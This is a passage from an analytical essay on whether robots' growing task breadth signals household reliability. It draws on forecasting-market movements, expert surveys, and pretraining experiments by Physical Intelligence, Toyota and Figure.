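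Neither the company's paper nor its post gives these two figures, and Shi doesn't say how many attempts they cover. The task is also only part of cooking a potato. Under the paper's scoring rules, the robot gets full marks for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer. It doesn't have to set a timer or take out the cooked potato.

The jump is very encouraging for people who think breadth was the main obstacle. The team changed how it explained the task and recorded no new movements, so the robot must already have been able to do the job. Shi blamed the early failures on the team's poor prompts. If many robot failures are like this, an early success rate of 5% is a poor guide to how much work remains, and better instructions could provide some of the reliability that Brooks expects to take decades.

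People who forecast reliability separately can cite the same jump. If rephrasing a request takes a robot from failing nearly always to succeeding nearly always, the robot isn't yet dependable for an owner who doesn't know the right phrase. Shi also says it's very hard to tell where the model will succeed or fail, and a company can't promise customers much if it can't predict which requests will work.

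The 95% may also be too high. If a team tries ten wordings 20 times each, and every wording really succeeds 80% of the time, the best one will score about 93% on average by luck. Luck can't explain a rise from 5%, but the chosen wording would probably score lower in a fresh test on another fryer in another kitchen.

The jump is good evidence that failures of understanding can be easy to fix, especially since a trained high-level model can learn to supply the wording. It is little evidence about physical failures, such as a potato slipping out of the gripper. A forecaster should therefore raise her estimate of the chance that reliability follows breadth, and raise it more if she thinks more household failures come from misunderstanding.

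There is also some doubt about how new the task was. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer in a home, plus recordings of a different robot arm in DROID, an open-source dataset. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID video the arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. The company concedes that nobody can say for certain which tasks are new to a model with so much training data, but argues that the practical result is the same because a user can ask for a task without collecting data for it. That argument is fair for common appliances, which a large dataset will probably include, but weaker for the odd situations that slowed self-driving, because few recordings resemble them.

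### Language models as a precedent

Language models gained breadth before they came into dependable use. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 and could translate, answer trivia questions and do many other tasks without training for each one. ChatGPT followed two years later, and agents able to do long pieces of work, such as Claude Code, arrived by 2025. Lee, who recounts this history in Understanding AI, writes that the potential was already clear in 2020 to those who knew where to look. He calls RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics.

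If he is right, a forecaster who waits for robots to become dependable before changing her mind will be late, as she would have been with language models. That precedent also suggests a shorter wait than the one for cars. After GPT-3, ChatGPT took two years to arrive and capable agents took about five, whereas a paid self-driving service came 8 to 15 years after Google's first demonstrations. A five-year wait after RT-2 would end in 2028.

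The forecast date depends on which robotics and language models are paired. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said π0.7 reminded him of GPT-2, which surprised researchers by writing a story about unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 came out in 2019, six years before Claude Code, and the same gap after π0.7 would end in 2032. Levine was describing his surprise, not proposing a schedule, and in the same interview he declined to say when such a system would be ready for real use.

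Even if robotics followed exactly the same path as language models, robots would still need time to become reliable enough to deploy after they could handle a broad range of tasks. Language model developers spent that period inventing techniques such as long-context reasoning and tool use. Whether robots can become reliable as quickly depends on several differences between text and physical work.

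One difference between chatbots and robots is the effort of checking their work. ChatGPT was useful while it still made many mistakes, because a reader could spot a bad answer and ask again. A robot may already have broken something by the time anyone notices its mistake, and an owner who watches the robot to prevent this loses the time it was supposed to save. Laundry is an exception, since the owner can check the pile afterwards.

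Robot data is also scarce. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, while RT-2 had about 130,000 robot demonstrations. Levine claims that once a model starts recombining what it has learned, its abilities grow more than in proportion to the data. Holson's impression is that each widening of conditions takes ten times as much data, which implies the opposite. Levine's claim is more favorable to the breadth view, but he made it in an interview and gave no measurements.

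Robots also have to be built, delivered and repaired, whereas ChatGPT reached people through computers and phones they already owned. An improved language model can reach every user the next day, but an improved robot model can reach only people who already have a suitable robot.

The comparison also fails on GPT-3's most striking feature, that it needed no training for each task. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* announced a trial service that lets developers fine-tune the company's latest model on their own data and run it on their robots. The company says general models greatly reduce the data and effort each new job takes. That is a real benefit of breadth, but three years after RT-2, customers are still adapting the model to their own jobs.

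### Surroundings designed for the robot

The main objection to the breadth view is that its examples of dependable narrow robots, Stretch and Vulcan, are reliable partly because of where they work. Vulcan is a fixed arm in an area without people, and it calls for human help when it can't handle an item. Stretch works on its own only while unloading, and an employee has to bring it to the right place. Rivière and Denain themselves say that warehouse picking succeeds because the environment can be "designed around the robot". The 99% figure may therefore be very weak evidence of how reliable a general robot would be in somebody's kitchen.

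A defender can answer that this supports her view. If robots are reliable in surroundings that never change, then change causes their failures, and broader models are getting better at coping with change. Vulcan already handles a wide variety of objects. A household can also make the robot's surroundings more predictable by keeping the laundry basket in one place and clearing the table before the robot starts.

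This answer is only partly right, because warehouse designers remove more than novelty. They also keep people away, choose simple jobs and avoid long sequences in which one mistake spoils the result. If errors were independent, a robot that racked each of the dishwasher's 24 dirty items with a warehouse-like 99% reliability would complete only 79% of loads. To meet the 90% threshold for this chore, it would need to get about 99.6% of items right.

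If a robot could correct four out of five of its own slips, the same 99% success rate would let it complete about 95% of loads. Recovery is the breadth view's best answer to the objection, because it requires handling situations nobody planned for. A dropped fork can land anywhere, and a robot that knows only the planned motion can't pick it up. The π0.7 researchers think recordings of imperfect attempts made their model more robust for a similar reason, by showing it a wider range of situations within each task.

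## What forecasts did after the models appeared

Public forecasts should show whether forecasters mistook breadth for reliability. Forecasting websites carry some questions that a robot could settle with one good demonstration and others that require it to succeed nearly every time. After watching a robot attempt many chores, forecasters who confused the two abilities would sharply raise their forecasts on both kinds of question, while those who distinguished them would mainly raise their forecasts about breadth.

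Even careful forecasters would raise their reliability forecasts a little. When the hypothetical forecaster raised her estimate of breadth by 40 points, her forecast for the full milestone rose by 8 points.

A steep rise in a reliability forecast could come from confusing breadth with reliability or from a considered opinion. Someone who already believed that breadth was the main obstacle and that reliability would follow could go from 4% to 72% after the same video without confusing the two. A reliability forecast that stays flat or falls while robots visibly take on a wider range of tasks is stronger evidence against confusion, because a confused forecaster should have raised it.

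### A reliable household robot before 2030

Manifold is a website where people bet play money, called mana, on future events. A "yes" share pays one mana if the event happens, so a price of 0.67 mana is a 67% forecast. Among public forecasts, Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, which has a deadline of January 1, 2030, comes closest to forecasting deployment reliability.

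The question resolves "yes" only if one robot, anywhere in the world, can work by itself in a variety of homes with stairs, pets and fragile objects. It must complete at least five chores from a list that covers cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, plant care and pet care. Its results must be at least as good as most people's, but it may take up to five times as long as the average person. Given full instructions, it can fail at no more than 5% of chores, where a failure is any error that a person would have to fix for the chore to reach even a minimum standard. Independent reviews, testimonials or case studies from real homes must document the performance, and users must be satisfied.

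The 5% limit is stricter than Rivière and Denain's 90% threshold and much looser than Brooks's 99.9%. A robot that did five chores a day and only just met the 5% limit would need help about once every four days. The criteria don't set a price or a minimum period of unattended operation, and they don't require the maker to put the robot on general sale.

Manifold's price on the reliability question fell 18 points, from 67% in January 2025 to 49% in December, the date of the latest archived price. Archived copies show 52% in July and 53% in November. The price fell even though Google introduced Gemini Robotics 1.5 that year and the humanoid maker Figure released a video of its Figure 03 robot doing housework.

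Part of the fall is due to time passing. If the robot were equally likely to arrive at any moment, a 67% chance with five years left would shrink to about 59% after eleven months without its arrival. Traders lowered the forecast by roughly another ten points. If the robot is more likely to arrive late in the decade than early, the passage of time explains even less of the fall.

A price of 67% implies at least a 67% chance that a robot with enough breadth will also be reliable and fast enough. A forecaster who puts that chance at 20% could not have agreed with the January price, however impressed she was by the videos. Taken at face value, the price already reflected something like the breadth view.

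An earlier price rise is the best candidate for a case where traders confused breadth with reliability. A trader noted that the price had risen from 40% in August 2024 to 60%, and by January 2025 it was 67%. If traders' estimate of reliability given breadth hadn't changed, it must have been at least 67% in August, and their estimate of the chance of breadth must have risen by about two thirds in five months. That is possible, but a growing belief that the robots in the videos were nearly dependable would explain the rise just as well. The trader asked what had changed, and copies of the page from the following year show no reply.

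### Questions about what robots can do

Metaculus is a forecasting website where users submit probabilities or dates without betting. It publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*. The full title of Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* specifies that the robot can learn new tasks from video and costs under $20,000. It mentions no failure rate or speed, so the question is mainly about breadth and price.

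Metaculus' *Will Tesla Bots be available to US consumers* (2024) and other pages on the site show that the forecast was 42% to 45% in October and November 2025. By July 2026 it was 74%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 would justify a rise from 45% to 74%. Users listed Physical Intelligence's post announcing π0.7, the model that did new tasks without demonstrations, as one reason for a higher forecast.

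Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* lists the same post among the reasons to expect an earlier date. In June 2026, the median forecast was August 2030. By October 2026, it was February 2030, according to Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae*.

Manifold's *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?* is a market on whether robots on sale will be able to unpack and assemble most IKEA furniture meant for one person to build. A robot that its maker trained specifically for the task would count. The market's probability rose from 30% on October 14, 2025, to 40% three weeks later.

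The next table sets these beside three forecasts for which the robot has to be reliable.

| Question | Reliability in the wording | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| General household robot before 2030 | At most 5% failures | 67% (January 2025) | 49% (December 2025) |
| Cook in unfamiliar kitchens before 2030 | At most 1% failures | 28% (May 2025) | 24% (September 2025) |
| Robot on sale that changes diapers | "Reliably and safely" | June 2040 (December 2024) | July 2041 (November 2025) |
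| IKEA furniture before 2030 | A capability | 30% (October 2025) | 40% (November 2025) |
| Robot under $20,000 that learns from video, before 2030 | A capability, in the title | 45% (November 2025) | 74% (July 2026) |
| Robot on sale that builds a computer | A capability, in the title | August 2030 (June 2026) | February 2030 (October 2026) |

All three forecasts that required reliability became more pessimistic, and all three about capabilities became more optimistic. Careful forecasters would produce this pattern, but the pessimistic changes happened in 2025 and most of the optimistic ones in 2026. The household question's archived prices end four months before π0.7, so they don't show whether its traders reacted to the best demonstration of breadth so far. If that price also rose sharply in 2026, the table would look quite different.

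Only the furniture question overlaps with the household one. In the weeks when the furniture price rose ten points, the household price was close to its July level, and by December it was lower. This is weak evidence that traders treated the two abilities differently.

### Stricter criteria and later dates

The cooking question has the hardest standard of the six. It resolves "yes" only if a robot can prepare at least twenty non-trivial dishes from an ordinary cookbook in three kitchens absent from its training, with a failure rate of at most 1%. The robot gets up to a week to learn its way around, but it can take no more than 1.3 times as long as a professional cook. Manifold's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, a copy of a Metaculus question, stood at 24% in September 2025, less than half the figure for the household robot question. The difference suggests that traders paid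 attention to the thresholds, although cooking may also be harder than five chores chosen by the maker.

The change in the Manifold price between May and September means almost nothing, because it came from only 30 mana of trading and one new trader. In May, the price was 28% and traders had exchanged 297 mana in total.

Changing a diaper is physically difficult, and parents would insist that a robot do it reliably. Metaculus' question on this task, *When will there be a robot available for sale*, had a median of June 2040 in December 2024, with a quarter of the probability after 2060 and 5% after 2100. By November 2025 the median had moved to July 2041, so the expected wait stayed between 15 and 16 years through a year of new robot models. Seventeen people had made forecasts at the first date and 18 at the second, so few of them may have looked at the question again.

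Metaculus also has a question on a reliable and general household robot, with nearly the same title as Manifold's. In November 2025 its 53 forecasters gave a median date of August 2032 and a 25% chance of a date before late April 2029. Linear interpolation between those dates gives about a 30% chance before 2030, compared with Manifold's price of 53% that month. The detailed criteria may differ, but this gap of about 23 points is larger than the change in Manifold's price over the whole year. The Metaculus question has only one archived reading, so no trend is available.

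The Coffee Test, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and make a cup of coffee. A single performance could be enough to pass. Manifold's *Will a robot be created that is capable of passing* stood at 73% in May 2026, much higher than the household robot question, although its deadline was a year earlier. Bettors seem to expect a robot to succeed once in an unfamiliar house well before one can do chores with only one failure in twenty. However, only 22 people had traded on the coffee question.

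### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys AI researchers about when machines will be able to do various things. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, and the October 2023 survey, which had 2,778. About 15% of the researchers the group reached in 2023 responded, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

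Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated when each of 39 tasks, including folding laundry, would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. About 250 people gave estimates for each task. They put at least a 50% chance on laundry folding becoming feasible by 2033.

Grace and colleagues rank tasks by how much earlier their forecast dates became between 2022 and 2023. Laundry is near the bottom, close to building with LEGO from instructions, among the tasks whose dates moved least or became later. Running a 5-kilometer city race faster than humans on two robot legs is in the top third, where dates became earlier. On average, the forecast dates moved one year earlier. But 15 of the 18 tasks that researchers had dated in the group's 2016 survey now had later dates.

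RT-2 and ChatGPT both came out between the two surveys, RT-2 less than three months before the second, but the forecast date for laundry did not become much earlier. RT-2 was poor at folding, so there was little reason for its release to change the date much. Even a much earlier date wouldn't have been evidence of confusion, because a laboratory could fold laundry on demand many years before it had a product that worked in every home.

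A better-known result of the surveys concerns the whole economy. Some respondents gave a date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others gave a date for every occupation. The table shows the years by which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
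| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A consistent forecaster would give nearly the same date for tasks and occupations, because an occupation consists of tasks and both definitions require machines to be better and cheaper than people. Yet researchers seem to think that a machine could do every piece of a job decades before it could do the job, which at first sight is the opposite of the mistake that Brooks describes. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause of the gap, but they suggest that it may come from framing. Respondents who got the occupation question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons and other specific workers, including one whose job they thought would be among the last to be automated.

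Another change in question format had a large effect. Researchers who picked a year for a given probability put machines that could do every task 17 years away, while those who picked a probability for a given year put them 34 years away. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. So the gap between tasks and occupations is strong evidence that wording matters but weak evidence that researchers forecast reliability separately.

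### Other reasons for the movements

General optimism about AI can change robot forecasts without any news about robots. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 37 years to 24, and their expected wait for machines that can do every occupation fell from about 142 years to 93. Both fell by about 35%, which would be a coincidence if respondents had been reacting to specific evidence about physical work. It seems more likely that they became more optimistic about AI in general, though their forecast for folding laundry didn't shift in the same way.

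Pessimism can spread in the same way. In December 2025 somebody asked why the household price hadn't risen over the year, and another trader answered that "timelines have extended in general". Other robot forecasts also became more pessimistic. The median in Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* moved from September 2026 to March 2027 over the same eleven months. In November 2024, the forecast in Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was 4.7 million sales before 2031 for robots that do domestic work. In October 2025, the forecast in an identically worded Metaculus question was 3.47 million. This weakens the case that traders lowered the household price because they saw how far demonstrations were from reliability. Confused forecasters could also have lowered it if they had become more pessimistic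 about AI as a whole.

The small number of forecasters matters most for the largest movement in the record, which was on the question about a robot under $20,000. That question had 72 forecasters in November 2025 and 112 in July 2026. The median could have reached 74% without anyone changing their mind if all 40 newcomers chose 74% or more and at least 16 of the original 72 already had. The extra weight on recent forecasts makes this even easier. The newcomers may well have come because of π0.7, but the jump would then be a change in who was forecasting as much as a change in belief.

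Play money distorts the household price in a different way. A bet on 2030 ties up mana for years, and one trader wrote that he would buy "yes" up to 70% if he had unlimited mana. Another was still confident but had run out. Large standing offers can also hold a price in place. In December 2025 somebody had an open offer to buy 10,000 mana of "yes" at 46%, just below the market price, and a pessimist would have had to bet against the whole offer to push the price below that. Earlier, when 496 people had traded, one of them remarked on how constant the price was at around 50%. Traders had offered more than 10,000 mana for "yes" in the 40s and about 15,000 for "no" at 55%, so news could move the price far only if it prompted enough betting to use up one of those offers.

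The price may have been high because traders read the criteria loosely. One trader called the question "pretty much a given" for the following year, then put the chance at 50% and explained that he expected one working robot in a laboratory, costing $1 million to run. The criteria require real homes and satisfied users, so he was forecasting an easier event. Others argued that the terms were generous because a single robot would do, or that the market should settle as "yes" even if the robot couldn't manage stairs. The question's author also keeps some discretion over the outcome. Traders who read the terms loosely would bet on "yes" after a good demonstration, and they would appear to be confusing breadth with reliability.

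Prices and manufacturing could account for much of the rise in the forecast for the $20,000 question. Of the question's 14 listed reasons, four concern cheap robots or China's support for making them, and six concern robots' learning or abilities, one of them as a reason for a lower forecast. 1X's Neo costs exactly $20,000, so a discount of one dollar would bring it under the limit. A fall in the price of motors could therefore raise this forecast without any progress in robots' abilities. Supply matters less for the household question, which requires only one robot, but it could determine the answer to questions about how many robots people will own. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, assume that robots have already learned most manual tasks and estimate how quickly factories could build them.

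### What traders wrote about demonstrations

Prices don't show why people traded. Only a handful of the 640 people who had bet on the household robot by December 2025 gave reasons in the comments, and they may not be typical. Metaculus's lists of reasons are no better evidence of motives. For example, the list for the $20,000 robot labels the claim that safety certification and unreliable motors will delay adoption as a reason for a higher forecast.

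Two comments did draw conclusions about reliability directly from a video. After Figure announced its second humanoid in August 2024, a trader wrote that "we're not too far away". In 2025 another called 60% "way too low" and linked to 1X's video channel. Someone replied that obviously staged laboratory demonstrations mainly show engineering talent, investment and marketing skill, and that he would change his own forecast when robots performed well in unexpected or adversarial surroundings.

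The argument over Figure 03 was more careful. One trader wrote that the robot had "almost all the proficiencies now" and bet 5 mana on "yes". Another answered that the company could have arranged the tasks, trained the robot specially for them and filmed several takes. A third asked whether anybody would trust it with an iron. Somebody who took the breadth view thought the robot was "very close" to meeting the laundry criterion. He admitted that it did the work imperfectly and wasn't yet reliable enough to satisfy users, but he was optimistic because four years remained.

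Some traders disagreed about what was holding robots back. An optimist on Manifold argued that software was the only bottleneck, since a person steering a robot by remote control can already do nearly all the chores. A pessimist responded to the general enthusiasm that nobody had yet built a home device with three motors in a row that was as dependable as an ordinary appliance. He listed dirty sensors, worn gripper surfaces, frayed cables and airborne kitchen grease, problems that better VLAs would do little to fix.

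Holson's update, from at least 15 years to at least six, is easier to interpret than any of these prices because he told Scientific American which part of his forecast had changed. In a smaller example on Manifold's Coffee Test page, a trader bet 50 mana on "yes" after watching a robot's launch video and wrote that a robot would probably pass the test in 2026. He then learned that the company was still gathering training data in its first customers' homes, and retracted the comment with an "Oops".

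## Whether broad training also makes robots more reliable

Some of the traders who became more hopeful about a dependable household robot after watching videos may have thought that the training that enabled the robot to do so many chores would also make it good at each one. If they were right, task breadth is evidence of reliability even before anyone has measured it.

Some forecasters argue that more varied training data both widens a robot's range of tasks and removes many of its failures at tasks it could already do. Others forecast reliability separately because they think broad training makes a robot mediocre at many tasks. They think reliability comes from work that a company must repeat for every job, such as recording demonstrations and fixing problems at the customer's site.

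An experiment can help decide between these views. Researchers pretrain one model on broad data, train both it and a model without pretraining on the same data for a task, and compare their success rates. The better model's success rate matters as much as the gap, since a rise from 5% to 50% is a large gain, but the robot would still fail half the time, which is too often to rely on.

### Holson's tasks with and without robot experience

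Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) compares models with and without robot pretraining on Holson's challenges. The company fine-tuned its latest model on each task, in most cases with under nine hours of data, and did the same with an ordinary vision-language model that had no robot pretraining. The company's model had an average success rate of 52%, while the ordinary model never completed a task. With partial credit, their average scores were 72% and 9%.

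When a robot has only a few hours of data for a hard task, pretraining on other robot data can raise its success rate from zero to about half. But the comparison can't show that variety caused the improvement, because the two models differed in the amount of robot data as well as its range. The ordinary model had learned from no robot data except the task's own, while Physical Intelligence pretrains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

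The company says it didn't do everything it could to raise the success rate and that the robots are often inconsistent on these tasks. It ran the tests itself and doesn't say how many attempts the robots made. In one task, the robot couldn't turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up because its gripper is too wide to fit inside the sleeve, a problem that training can't fix.

### Toyota's blind trials

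The most careful test so far is the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). The team pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations from more than 500 of the institute's own tasks and a selection of public data. "Large behavior model" is the team's term for a network that learns movements from many tasks. The model takes the same inputs as a VLA.

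The team compared this pretrained model with a version also fine-tuned on one task, and with a specialist of the same design trained only on that task's demonstrations. All three models controlled a pair of robot arms at a table. The tasks ranged from putting a kiwi in the middle of the table to coring an apple, slicing it and wiping the knife.

The person running each real trial didn't know which model was in control, and the order was random. To give every model the same starting setup, the tester matched the objects on the table to a picture laid over the live camera view. Each model made 50 attempts at each task in each condition on real robots and 200 in simulation, about 1,800 real and more than 47,000 simulated attempts in total. Some real trials changed the conditions, for example by using unfamiliar objects, extra clutter or a different robot station. The changes in simulation were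 mainly to lighting, colors and textures.

The table counts the comparisons in which the fine-tuned model's success rate beat the specialist's by more than chance would easily explain.

| Tasks and conditions | Real robots | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the pretraining data, usual conditions | 2 of 3 | 3 of 16 |
| Tasks in the pretraining data, changed conditions | 2 of 5 | 10 of 16 |
| Simple new tasks, usual conditions | not tested | 2 of 3 |
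| Simple new tasks, changed conditions | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Long new tasks, usual conditions | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Long new tasks, changed conditions | not tested | 1 of 5 |

In most of the other comparisons, the test found no clear difference between the two, but when the team pooled the tasks, the fine-tuned model did better in both usual and changed conditions. In simulation, its advantage on tasks from the pretraining data was much more consistent when conditions changed. RT-2's gains over RT-1 had also come in unfamiliar conditions. These results support the common cause, because conditions in a home change often and an owner would call a robot that handles those changes more reliable.

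However, broad training helped only when the robot also had demonstrations of the particular job. Before fine-tuning on them, the pretrained model was indistinguishable from the specialist in five of eight comparisons on real robots and worse in the other three.

Pretraining also cut the number of demonstrations a job requires by a factor of three to five. On the task of setting a breakfast table, a specialist trained on all the demonstrations never succeeded, and a pretrained model fine-tuned on only 15% of them did better. People who hold the breadth view can argue that reliability will therefore take much less effort to achieve. But the researchers also think that a developer with plenty of data for one task might manage with less pretraining. A company that needs very high reliability will probably collect that data anyway, so breadth may matter least where reliability requirements are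 highest.

The team pretrained versions of the model on a quarter of the institute's tasks, half of them, all of them, and all of them plus the public data, then fine-tuned each version on five long tasks in simulation. With 15% of the demonstrations, every increase in pretraining brought a clear improvement. The team measured partial completion because full successes were too rare to distinguish the models. The larger sets also contained more hours of data, so the improvement can't be credited to variety alone. Physical Intelligence's test of π0.7 without the most varied 20% of its robot data better separates the effects of variety and amount, but it measured success on new short tasks, not reliability on a known one.

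One result suggests that a broad model can develop odd faults. In a simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded in only 33.5% of 200 attempts, far fewer than either the specialist or the same model before fine-tuning. In 89 attempts the robot never left its starting position. It did not freeze this way under changed conditions. Such a fault would especially annoy an owner because it can't be predicted from the task.

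The trials can't show whether pretraining would take a robot from 95% to 99%. The team chose tasks on which it expected about half the attempts to succeed, because differences between models are easiest to see at that rate. It also tested only one training run per model, so some differences may be due to chance. After the trials, the researchers found that a coding error had given the pretrained model wrongly scaled data. Their smaller repeat in simulation suggests the error made little difference in usual conditions but lowered the model's performance in changed ones, so the published figures may understate the benefit of pretraining. The institute was testing its own models, but the blind procedure gave testers little chance to favor one.

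### Thirty rented homes

Toyota tested its robots at laboratory tables. In September 2026, Figure ran the comparison in homes with Helix 2.5, the model that controls its humanoids. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for the test. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds.

Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026). To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy. It had up to three minutes to fold each towel, and the corners had to meet within about an inch. When it made the bed, the pillows and both top corners of the duvet had to reach the upper third of the mattress, with the cover smooth. The robot got no credit for a partly finished chore,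 and an attempt counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety.

For each chore, Figure used one frozen version of the model in all 30 homes. It had collected the data for the chores elsewhere, and none of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in that data. Figure's term "zero-shot" therefore applies to the homes and the objects, but not to the chores, which the robot had already learned.

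Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Леви's commentary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*. A second model with the same design and the same chore data but no pretraining succeeded in 8.3% of attempts by Леви's account and 9% by Infobae's. The judges didn't know which model they were watching.

The pretraining data, which Figure calls Index, consists of videos of people doing everyday activities. Levy writes that more than 86,000 people a week contribute, using a phone app or wearable cameras. The breadth in this experiment is therefore in human behavior. The robot got better at chores it had already learned, in places it had never seen, so the experiment tests the common cause more directly than Holson's challenges do.

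Pretraining raised the average success rate from 9% to 56%, which cut the share of failed attempts by about half, from 91% to 44%. If tidying succeeded at the average rate, each room had 14 toys and errors were independent, the robot would have to handle about 96% of toys correctly to clear 56% of rooms, and the model without pretraining would have handled about 84%. Pretraining would then have cut the errors per toy to about a quarter of what they were, a large gain for a single change in training.

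Some of the gap arises because the comparison model started from random weights, without the web pretraining that an ordinary VLA gets. RT-2 did just as badly in unfamiliar conditions when Google trained it without web data. Figure didn't test a version with web pretraining, so its result doesn't show how much the human videos would add to an ordinary VLA. The Holson comparison gives some reason to think they would add a lot, since its ordinary vision-language model completed nothing despite having web pretraining.

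Infobae reports that Figure's earlier model, Helix 02, ran a logistics operation for 200 hours on its own but depended on data from the places where it worked. Helix 2.5 needed only half as much data for its chores, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). It failed 44% of the time in a test without local data. The two tests involved different jobs, so they don't measure how much giving up local data reduced reliability.

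The videos also show behavior that success rates don't capture. In one, the robot missed its grasp on the last toy and tried again from another angle, so it can recover from some slips. A person handed it the basket. In another, the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, which is well within Figure's limit but slow compared with a person.

All these numbers come from Figure, and no independent peer reviewer had checked them when Gulf News published *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. The company cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The scoring was strict for a company test, and Adcock posted about four hours of video.

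### Learning from practice

A robot that learns only by imitation rarely outperforms the people who steered it during the demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (November 2025) describes a way to overcome this limit with reinforcement learning, which trains the robot on the outcomes of its own attempts.

The robot first learns a task from demonstrations and then attempts it hundreds of times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake. A separate network, the value function, is trained on these recordings to estimate from the scene how many more time steps the robot needs to finish, with failed attempts counted as extremely long ones.

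The value function then grades the robot's movements. If *V* is minus the expected number of remaining steps, the advantage of a stretch of *N* steps is

*A* = *V*(after) − *V*(before) − *N*.

Suppose the value function estimates that 3,000 steps remain, or one minute at the robot's 50 steps a second. One second later, it estimates 2,900. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is *A* = −2,900 + 3,000 − 50 = 50. If the shirt had slipped and the estimate had risen to 3,200, the advantage would have been −250.

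Movements whose advantage exceeds a threshold get the label "Advantage: positive" in the training data, and the others get a negative label. The model learns from all of them, so bad attempts still show it what the negative label means. The developers always label expert corrections positive. When the robot works, its input includes the positive label, which steers it toward the better movements. Wasted time lowers the advantage, as mistakes do, so the method trains for speed as well as success.

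Physical Intelligence compared the model after practice with the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone. For making espresso and folding button-up shirts, practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the button-up shirts. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots raised throughput by 50% without any human corrections. Assembling cardboard boxes took 960 attempts per round, 360 of them with an expert standing by to correct the robot. Throughput on that task fell after the first round before doubling after the second.

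The highest success rate, 97%, came from the narrowest test. The robot folded one orange T-shirt that always started flat on the table in the same awkward position, and a fold counted only if the collar was centered and facing up. Reaching 97% took two rounds of 600 attempts. Practice evidently works well for removing a particular mistake once someone has identified it.

Broad pretraining still contributed, because every model in the comparison had it. The researchers point out that their method explores little and mostly refines what the robot already does, which works when the robot starts out reasonably competent. A robot that never succeeds would give the value function almost nothing to learn from. Breadth may therefore help reliability mainly by making the robot competent enough to learn from practice.

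That practice needs people to label attempts, reset the shirt and sometimes take over the controls. With a 200-second limit, 600 attempts at folding T-shirts take at most about 33 hours of robot time, which a company can easily spare. No owner would reset a shirt 600 times at home, so practice will help robots in homes mainly if its benefits carry over from one place to another.

In one encouraging example from *π\*0.6*, the robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruptions. With a limit of 500 seconds per item, it would have handled at least 14 items. But the paper gives no success rate for this run, and a robot can keep going while folding badly. Even if all 14 folds were good, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time would get 14 good folds in a row in nearly one run out of four.

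### What autonomy measured at customer sites

Laboratory tests leave out most of what happens at a business with real customers. In Physical Intelligence's *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (2026), two companies that use its models describe their results. Weave's robots fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's pack online orders in warehouses. The two companies wrote their own sections, but they also chose what to measure, and their supplier published the results.

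After moving from the π0.5 model to π0.6, Weave reported that its robots worked autonomously for a larger share of the time, and Ultra reported a higher success rate. We can't learn much about the effect of breadth from these gains, because π0.6 was trained on data from more kinds of robot and also had a larger network.

Weave ran a more informative comparison between two fine-tuned versions of π0.6, only one of which Physical Intelligence had pretrained on data that included Weave's. That version needed 50% fewer human interventions per load of laundry and had 42% fewer cases of missing a grasp at least twice in a row. Ultra's robots also packed more items per hour when Ultra's data was included in pretraining. These gains came from adding the customer's own data to a broad mixture, so they are evidence for the value of data from the job. Weave didn't report whether the same data would help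 at a business that had contributed none.

Ultra also published an unbroken recording of a robot packing orders for a full shift "at 96.4% autonomy", but doesn't define autonomy. Weave's chart measures it as a percentage of total time. If Ultra's figure works the same way, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If each intervention lasted ten seconds, the robot would need help about every five minutes; if each lasted a minute, it would need help about every half hour. A manager therefore couldn't work out from the percentage alone how many robots one remote worker could look after.

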